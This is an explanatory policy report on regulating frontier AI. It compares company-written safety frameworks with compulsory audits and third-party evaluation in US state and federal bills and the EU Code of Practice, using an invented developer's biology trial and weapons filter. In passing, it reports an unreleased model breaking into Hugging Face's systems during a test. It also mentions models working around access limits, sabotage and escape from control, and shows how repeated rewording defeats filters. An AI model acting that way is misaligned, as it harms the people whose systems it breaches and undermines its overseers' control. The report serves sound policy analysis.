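# Mandatory Third-Party Evaluation of Frontier AI Models versus Company-Set Safety Standards

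## What the two approaches are and how they differ

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write software, answer questions about laboratory work and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, mostly set their own safety standards. They choose which dangers to look for, how to test for them, which outsiders may run tests, and when a model is fit to release. The main alternative is mandatory third-party evaluation, in which the law requires each developer to let an independent body examine its models and records and judge whether its safeguards are good enough, with findings made public.

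Illinois has enacted a rule that falls between the two approaches. Once a year, a third party checks whether a company has followed its own safety standard, but does not judge the standard itself. People often treat this check and full evaluation as the same thing, though a company can pass one and fail the other.

The rules cover only some models and only some harms. US laws and bills usually define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is convenient in law because a regulator can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do, but the count is only loosely related to danger. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer a definition that moves with the field, covering general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

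Legislators are concerned with catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, serious criminal conduct by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. This definition excludes biased hiring software and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Brundage and colleagues want a broader scope, with auditors also covering ordinary malfunctions, data theft and social harms such as addiction.

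### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Larch is about to release a new model. Larch has a safety framework, a written statement of which dangers it tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. One chapter covers biological weapons.

Larch begins with an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. It recruits 80 biology graduates, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and asks everyone for a plan to grow a harmless virus that takes much the same skills to grow as a dangerous one. Specialists mark the plans out of 100 without knowing who had which tool. The framework sets a threshold of 15 points. If the model raises the average mark by at least that much, Larch must treat it as dangerous in biology and add a safeguard before release. The graduates with the model average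 61 and the others 38, a gap of 23 points, so the model is over the threshold.

The safeguard is a filter, a second, smaller program that checks each request and blocks those that look like weapons work. The framework requires the filter to block at least 90% of 1,000 dangerous test requests, and it blocks 930. Larch's safety committee reads both results and recommends release, the chief executive signs off, and the model goes on sale.

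The trial with the graduates measured a capability, and the run of 1,000 requests measured a safeguard. Larch could also have tested for tendencies, such as whether the model works around limits on its own access to finish a task faster. None of these tests measures the danger directly. Nobody can stage a real attack, so a plan for a harmless virus stands in for one. Good stand-ins are hard to find. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

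Larch also had a good deal of freedom. It chose 15 points rather than 5 and 90% rather than 99.9%. It decided to recruit biology graduates and selected the test requests. Different choices could have kept the same model off the market or allowed its release without a filter.

### Five questions

Suppose that Larch hires an outside laboratory to repeat the filter test. Of the five questions, this changes only the answer to who runs the test. Larch can truthfully announce that independent experts have tested its safeguards, but it still wrote the 90% rule, picked the laboratory and paid for the work. It can keep the laboratory's report private if the contract allows, and it can release the model whatever the report contains.

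The first question is who writes the standard, in this case who sets the 15 points and the 90%. The second is who does the testing, and so decides how hard to try to get past the filter and when to stop. The third is who chooses and pays the tester, since a testing laboratory that hopes for another contract has a reason to please whoever hires it. The fourth is who publishes the result and decides which sensitive passages to remove beforehand. The last is what follows from a bad result, which could be nothing, a fine, an order to repair the safeguard, or a ban on release.

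Most outside testing today changes who does the testing but leaves the developer largely in control of the rest. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A law can also change some parts of this arrangement without changing others. The Massachusetts proposal, for example, would make evaluators' findings public but give the state no power to halt development based on them.

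The table sets four arrangements against the five questions. Each column describes a typical form, and actual bills vary.

| | Company standard with optional outside testing | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment by a licensed evaluator | Testing by a government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The company | The company, sometimes above a legal minimum | The law sets the goal; the evaluator proposes methods and the government approves them | The government |
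| Who tests? | Company staff, plus any outsiders the company invites | Company staff test the model; an outside auditor checks their records and controls | A private evaluator with access to internal material | Government scientists, sometimes with contractors |
| Who chooses and pays the tester? | The company | The company, under rules against conflicts of interest | The company, from among evaluators that hold a licence | The government, from public money or fees |
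| Who publishes the result? | The company, as far as it wishes or a disclosure law requires | The company, usually with redactions | The company, with redactions; the government can see the full report | The government body, if anyone |
| What follows from a bad result? | The company decides | A fine, where the law makes the framework binding | Recommended repairs and a report to government; in some bills, a possible emergency order | Anything from private advice to a refusal of permission to release |

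In three of the four columns, the company still chooses and pays its evaluator, although readers might well assume otherwise from the words "mandatory" and "independent." Licensing narrows the list of evaluators the company can choose from, and the government can remove evaluators from that list, but the company is still the evaluator's client.

Government testing covers the widest range of outcomes, from examining AI systems to deciding whether they can be released. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes draft federal legislation that would write CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law and have its director oversee evaluations of American and foreign systems. Some proposals go much further and would have a government body approve each system before release, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party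 AI Assessment Right* (2026). The same article lists two ideas that don't fit well into any of the categories: a single semi-independent testing organisation for the whole industry, and outside staff who work permanently inside the companies.

The two approaches can also be used together. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit, and the largest of them would also need an assessment by a licensed evaluator.

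### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose a compliance auditor examines Larch. The auditor confirms that the trial took place with 80 graduates, that the markers did not know who had used the model, and that the 23-point gap led Larch to add a filter. The auditor also confirms that the filter stopped 930 of 1,000 requests, more than the 900 the framework required, and sees from the minutes that the committee met. The auditor correctly reports that Larch has kept every promise it made.

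A person who wants help with a weapon, however, can ask more than once. The filter misses 7 requests in 100, and Larch made no commitment about customers who keep trying. If each reworded request has a separate 7% chance of slipping past, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. With thirty attempts it is about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, because a request that the filter catches reliably may fail every time, and a determined person learns from each refusal. Even so, a 90% rule may protect against very little, even if the company follows it.

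An evaluator making an adequacy assessment would start from that weakness and judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, whatever the company promised. The evaluator might recommend that Larch close an account after a few refusals or raise the 90% figure. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the job of the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators is to find out whether a company has a framework that, "when followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk."

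A company can also fail a compliance audit but pass an adequacy evaluation. For example, a rival of Larch might promise a filter that stops 99.9% of dangerous requests, achieve 99.5%, and close any account after its second refusal. A compliance auditor would have to record a broken promise, so on compliance alone Larch would look like the more responsible company. But an attacker would get at most two tries per account, with roughly a 1% chance of success, and an adequacy evaluator who was satisfied that people could not easily open new accounts might find the arrangement sound.

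*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Donnie Fowler, who heads OpenAI's state policy work, likened the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The analogy reasonably conveys the difference in effort but leaves out the difference in standard. The state decides what a car inspector checks, whereas the Illinois auditor works largely from a document that the company wrote.

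Judging adequacy requires someone to decide what "good enough" means, whereas a compliance auditor can usually find the answer by comparing a company's records with its promises. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. For Larch, that would mean weighing the value of a useful research assistant against a small and unknown probability of an epidemic. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same filter without either making an error that a third could identify. This reliance on judgement is behind much of the resistance to mandatory evaluation, but also much of the case for it, since the company currently makes the same judgement alone.

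Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing to include both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards, while others use "audit" only for the compliance check. Readers of a headline about compulsory audits therefore can't tell whether anyone will judge the standard itself.

### How the question reached legislatures

In 2023 the US government's main contribution was the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, after legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. Activity increased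 in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Illinois also enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it was the first state law to require yearly outside audits. California added SB 813 and AB 1405 in September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Virginia's measure that year was HB 797, which the Transparency Coalition includes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Congress has moved more slowly. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The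 Massachusetts Senate passed its proposal in July as part of an economic development bill, S.3228. The House version has no such provision, and negotiators from the two chambers had still not agreed on a text in early December. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) gives their deadline as 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills lapse.

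## The case for standards set by developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the company that trains a model set its safety standard. Supporters of this approach argue that nobody outside a frontier developer yet knows enough to write a better standard, and that a test written into law this year may measure the wrong thing next year. They can also cite *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, which says that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on earlier company frameworks.

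### How a safety framework works

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run in much the same order as Larch's, and the companies revise them as they learn.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such a weapon, and the higher if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out damaging sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research. A model would cross it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation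 was a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3), so a year at double speed would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy and sets High and Critical thresholds for the dangers it tracks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet legal duties in California and the EU, and sorts capabilities into three tiers. In biology, a model reaches tier 2 when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* pairs its thresholds with early-warning tests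 meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold.

OpenAI starts with quick evaluations, each with a pass mark set in advance. A low score can help rule out a danger, but a high score isn't enough to confirm one. Staff then consider slower evidence, such as human experts' attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, before reaching an overall judgement. OpenAI treats each result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users with better tools may later get more out of it.

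Astra, an OpenAI model, went through this process in 2026. On 7 August, after several days of internal tests, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI had written itself. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which calls for stronger safeguards.

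Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt separately from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it does not promise to meet the industry list if other developers do not. The two lists are nearly the same for basic help with weapons, where Anthropic commits to filters at least as robust as its first set, access controls, rewards for people who find ways past the filters, and security measures. The lists differ for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports.

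GovAI recounts that the first RSP committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version commits the company to delay in narrower cases, chiefly when it has a clear lead or when all its closest competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise leaves room to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

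At Anthropic, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, see the result, and must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models are just as dangerous. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and company leaders decide.

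Anthropic must seek an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the published version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The company's officers, board or trust decide whether the omissions are that serious, and the trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and may publish their criticisms. Anthropic also voluntarily has a third party check about once a year whether it has followed its main procedures. OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts.

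Anthropic and OpenAI both revise their standards often. Anthropic has issued at least nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. The company was still writing the framework for that documentation.

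### Expertise

Company staff have worked with a model throughout its training and know which test results to distrust. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says, "Internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes." An outsider who has two weeks with an unfamiliar model may fail to elicit its full capabilities and so overstate its safety. California accepted much of this reasoning. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

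However, evaluators need to understand how people make weapons or break into networks as well as how the model works, and developers may not be experts in those fields. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified areas, and OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting.

Insiders can also misjudge their own systems. In 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki publicly attributed to the company underestimating what the model could do. The episode weakens the claim that familiarity with a system is enough, though an outsider might have made the same mistake.

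The expertise argument is a good reason for company staff to do most of the testing, but a weaker one for the company to make the final decision, since an outside examiner can read the records and question the staff who did the work. It would be a reason to oppose every requirement for outside evaluation only if evaluators knew so much less than company staff that their conclusions misled people.

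### Flexibility and a young science

Anthropic's revisions to its own standards are some of the best evidence for flexibility. In 2024 the company stopped naming its tests in advance because, it explained, its most accurate tests changed so often that even asking its own board to approve them beforehand was impractical. It also moved from testing every three months to every six, after finding that the shorter interval pushed teams to run frequent tests when they could have been improving them. It dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin, meant to ensure that a model would not develop a dangerous capability between tests, because the science could not yet support a precise figure. In 2026 it reworded the automated-research threshold twice in four months.

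A legislature could hardly keep up with that. Suppose a state had written Larch's biology trial into law, with its 80 graduates and 15 points. If next year's models could run laboratory equipment themselves, a trial of written plans would miss much of the danger, and Larch would still have to pay for it. Ziosi calls this an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

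Companies that can improve their own standards can also loosen them, and they do not always improve them in time. Constantin reported that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, and the monitoring required roughly 20% more computing. No statute would have produced that rule within weeks, but no outsider had the authority to demand it before the breach.

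Because the science is immature, it is also harder to rely on the developer alone. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like." A fixed number in a statute would not make such an assessment more objective, but a reviewer with no stake in the release might catch an error in it.

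The need for flexibility and the immaturity of the science are therefore strong arguments against laws that prescribe particular tests and pass marks. They have much less force against a law that tells an evaluator to judge whether safeguards are adequate and lets the methods change. Such a law would still face some difficulty because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, without technical standards assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

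### Secrets, reputation and existing law

The argument from secrecy applies to any outside examination, including a modest compliance audit. A thorough evaluator may need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, or a description of how the filters work, and a thief could use either. Each additional organisation that holds such material gives thieves another place to steal it from. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after proving that they can protect it.

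Still, Anthropic plans to give its external reviewers Risk Reports with almost nothing removed, under a duty of confidentiality. It evidently thinks the danger of sharing this information is manageable with the right reviewer. The need for secrecy is a good reason for strict security rules and for doing sensitive work on the developer's premises, but it hardly justifies excluding all outsiders.

The remaining argument is that markets and existing law already give developers enough reason to be safe. If so, no mandate would be needed. A developer whose model helped cause a disaster would lose customers and face negligence lawsuits. Business customers can ask about safety before they buy, and consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims. These pressures probably work well for faults that customers notice. They work poorly for catastrophic risk, because customers get most of their information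 about it from the developer, and a court can't collect more than the company and its insurers have. Anthropic describes safety work as sometimes "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities," and it publishes goals partly to push itself to do that work anyway.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with most to lose from outside mandates, no longer oppose them in principle. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for uniform transparency and accountability rules, and for stronger public institutions that would test models before release and support independent assessments. OpenAI's wording is looser, and supporting assessments falls short of requiring them, but neither company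 argues that developers should answer only to themselves.

### What the Frontier Model Forum wants from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessors in the industry's fullest account of their role. They can confirm the company's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. They can test the model with their own methods, including attempts to defeat its safeguards. They can also supply skills or staff the company lacks, though they are then helping with the assessment more than checking it.

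An assessor confirming Larch's results might mark the graduates' plans again, or ask whether a plan for a harmless virus is useful evidence about a dangerous one. An assessor using independent methods would ignore the 1,000 test requests and try to get past the filter as an attacker would. A virologist lending expertise might help Larch design the trial.

The Forum thinks outside evaluation is most valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is highly specialised. For a model far from any threshold, a limited check may be enough. The Forum sees less value in outsiders repeating known results or assessing a version unlike the one customers will use. Rerunning tests takes a lot of time and computing, and an exact repeat may be impossible without revealing company secrets. Reviewers who only read documents will miss faults that appear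 when someone runs the system.

These observations about testing are sensible, and an evaluator working under a legal mandate would also have to take them seriously. But the Forum leaves the timing and depth of the work to the developer, and its account deliberately excludes regulatory compliance assessments. It also says that company staff could do some of the open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the main testing team.

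### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The main duties in SB 53 apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, decides on release, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to serious incidents and handles risks from its own internal use. The statute specifies the topics, but companies still choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

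The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, provided it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must normally report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send that office summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

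SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework its approach to using third parties, and to state in its release report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. On its face, the law would allow a company to meet both requirements by writing that it used none.

Ziosi notes that California's SB 53 has inspired similar rules in New York. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a test that called for a judgement about whether the model was safe enough. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that test and brought the act close to SB 53. It now requires developers to publish frameworks but does not require outside evaluation. The act requires faster incident reports than California does, within 72 hours, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial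 Services to oversee large developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In California, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can pursue. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small compared with the revenue of a company large enough to be covered, but a public finding that it broke a safety promise could cost it more.

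The law also may not enforce every safety promise a company makes. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document required by SB 53 and keeps its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond legal requirements, as a separate policy. Anthropic likewise describes its RSP as voluntary and addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance documents. A company could therefore abandon an ambitious voluntary commitment without breaking its statutory framework, though California also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

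Suppose Larch's filter blocks 850 of the 1,000 dangerous requests and Larch releases the model anyway. Larch has broken its 90% rule and could be fined. If it had first lowered the rule to 85%, the release would have been lawful, though Larch would have had to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to rerun the test or inspect the records, so the attorney general would probably learn of the violation only if Larch disclosed it or an employee reported it.

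## Compulsory checks against a company's own framework

Under SB 53, California might never learn that Larch had released its model with a filter that blocked 850 test requests when its own framework required 900. A compulsory compliance audit is meant to catch such a breach. The company still writes the standard, but the law makes it hire an outsider to check whether it has complied. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. Illinois has passed such a rule, and the FRONTIER Act would create a national one. The European Union also lets companies write their own frameworks, but there the outsiders test the models.

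### The Illinois law

The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

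From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. The list is similar to California's.

The audits start on the same date or 90 days after a company first meets the size test, whichever is later. Every year the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty. The audit covers more than the framework, because that section also requires release reports, regular reports to the state summarizing the risks from internal use, and truthful public statements about safety.

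Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had brought in a few specialists could probably qualify. The state does not license or approve auditors. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. The company pays for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

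The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. It must also list the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the method. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

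The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which goes a little beyond checking promises. This includes whether the company has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them real authority. Suppose Larch's safety committee met before every release, as the framework required, but always received the test results the day after. The auditor could write that the committee had no power to stop a release, but would still have no mandate to say that 90% is too low.

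An audit report that finds a breach carries no penalty in itself, but the attorney general can sue over the breach for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. A company that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties.

Other parts of the act start sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the whistleblower protections and the duty to file a disclosure statement with the state. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not read one until late 2028 or even 2029. If a company revises its framework as often as Anthropic has revised its policy, an auditor will also have to work out which promises applied on which day.

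### The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act

Section 4(c) of the federal bill uses much of the same wording as the Illinois act. A large developer would have to hire a third party every year, neither could have a financial interest in the other, and pay could not depend on the result. The report would have the same contents as the one in the Illinois act. The duty would begin a year after the bill became law.

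The U.S. House of Representatives text of the federal bill defines a large developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A start-up that had spent $3 billion and taken in $200 million would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. The federal test seems better for deciding which companies to audit, since a company can train a dangerous model well before it has much to sell.

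The federal auditor would also have wider access. Illinois provides access to "materials", while the federal bill would provide timely access to records, personnel and systems. A federal auditor of Larch could interview the engineer who ran the 1,000 requests and might be able to watch the filter work, while an Illinois auditor might have to rely on the log. However, the federal audit would cover only compliance with the framework, not the company's other disclosures.

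The largest difference is in the penalties. The bill allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. If Larch sold its model for 60 days with the filter that blocked only 850 requests, it could owe up to $60 million. In Illinois it might owe at most $1 million, if a court treated the whole period as a single first violation. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order Larch to comply, and state attorneys general who had opted in to receive federal safety reports could sue as well.

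If Congress passed the bill, companies might not need two audits. Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law that the state agency has designated, as long as the law requires third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, although signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must meet their legal duties in some other way. The Future of Life Institute's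 *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, includes a statement from the experts who chaired the drafting that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

A signatory writes its own framework. For each risk, it must normally define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and it must justify its view of which risks are acceptable. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. At least once a year after release, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, though its own staff can do both reviews.

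Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must carry out a full risk assessment. For this assessment, it must run its own tests and have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and sound information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The company must give them enough information, time and access, including, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

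The Code has two exceptions. A signatory can go without external evaluators if:

- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question; or
- the signatory fails to appoint adequately qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

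The first exception depends on two sets of conditions. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The company must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

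- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, and has no other reasonable grounds, to think that the risk is materially greater.

A company applies this test to each risk separately. If Larch's next model were better at hacking but no better at biology, Larch might skip the outside biology evaluation but would still need one for cyberattacks. A flagship model that improves on all earlier models should rarely qualify for an exemption.

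The second exception could matter more. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) found that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Larch could advertise for four weeks, find no suitable evaluator and release the model based on its own tests, so long as it allowed for the added uncertainty. Larch would have to explain to the AI Office why an exception applied, and the office could reject the explanation. But the Code does not require Larch to wait until an evaluator becomes available.

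An evaluator working under the Code might find that Larch's filter fails once a request has been reworded ten times, a fault that an Illinois auditor would have no reason to look for. Unlike the auditor, the evaluator would not check whether Larch had followed its framework, and Larch would still decide, after seeing the results, whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler,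 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Enforcing the rules well will require enough staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs who drafted the Code had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

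### Why supporters prefer a compliance audit

The main attraction of these checks is that they don't require agreement on what is safe. Legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a company should do what it has promised, and the lopsided votes in Illinois suggest that they do. A breach is also easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard, because a court can compare the 850 requests that Larch's filter blocked with the 900 that Larch promised to block.

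A compliance audit should also be cheaper. The auditor reads records, interviews staff where the law allows it, and compares the findings with the company's published framework. Few of these tasks require the scarce experts who can get past a model's filters or judge a plan for growing a virus. But nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois act, so any estimate of the cost is a guess.

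Companies would know in advance what an auditor will look for, because they wrote the framework. Whether the law as a whole is predictable depends partly on other states. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork.

Ryan reports that OpenAI would prefer a uniform standard across states, in line with the Illinois law, to the Massachusetts plan, under which outsiders would assess a model's dangers at least every 120 days. Fowler, the company's head of state policy, said that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI has an interest in the lighter rule, but a company that operates everywhere can also fairly complain about having to meet several different rules.

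Fowler's comparison of the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection is a reasonable defence of the audit, since an inspection is quick and worth having even though the mechanic doesn't examine the engine. But new cars in the United States must already meet federal standards for brakes, lights and crash protection, which their makers did not write, and there is no comparable federal standard for frontier models.

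The Transparency Coalition, which supports third-party audits, compares them to the work of the big accounting firms, whose reputations depend on the accounts they approve. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. This comparison has the same weakness as the car inspection, because financial auditors apply accounting rules that neither they nor their clients wrote. If each company could define profit for itself, an honest auditor could confirm that it had followed its own definition, but investors would learn very little.

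### Vague promises and minimum contents

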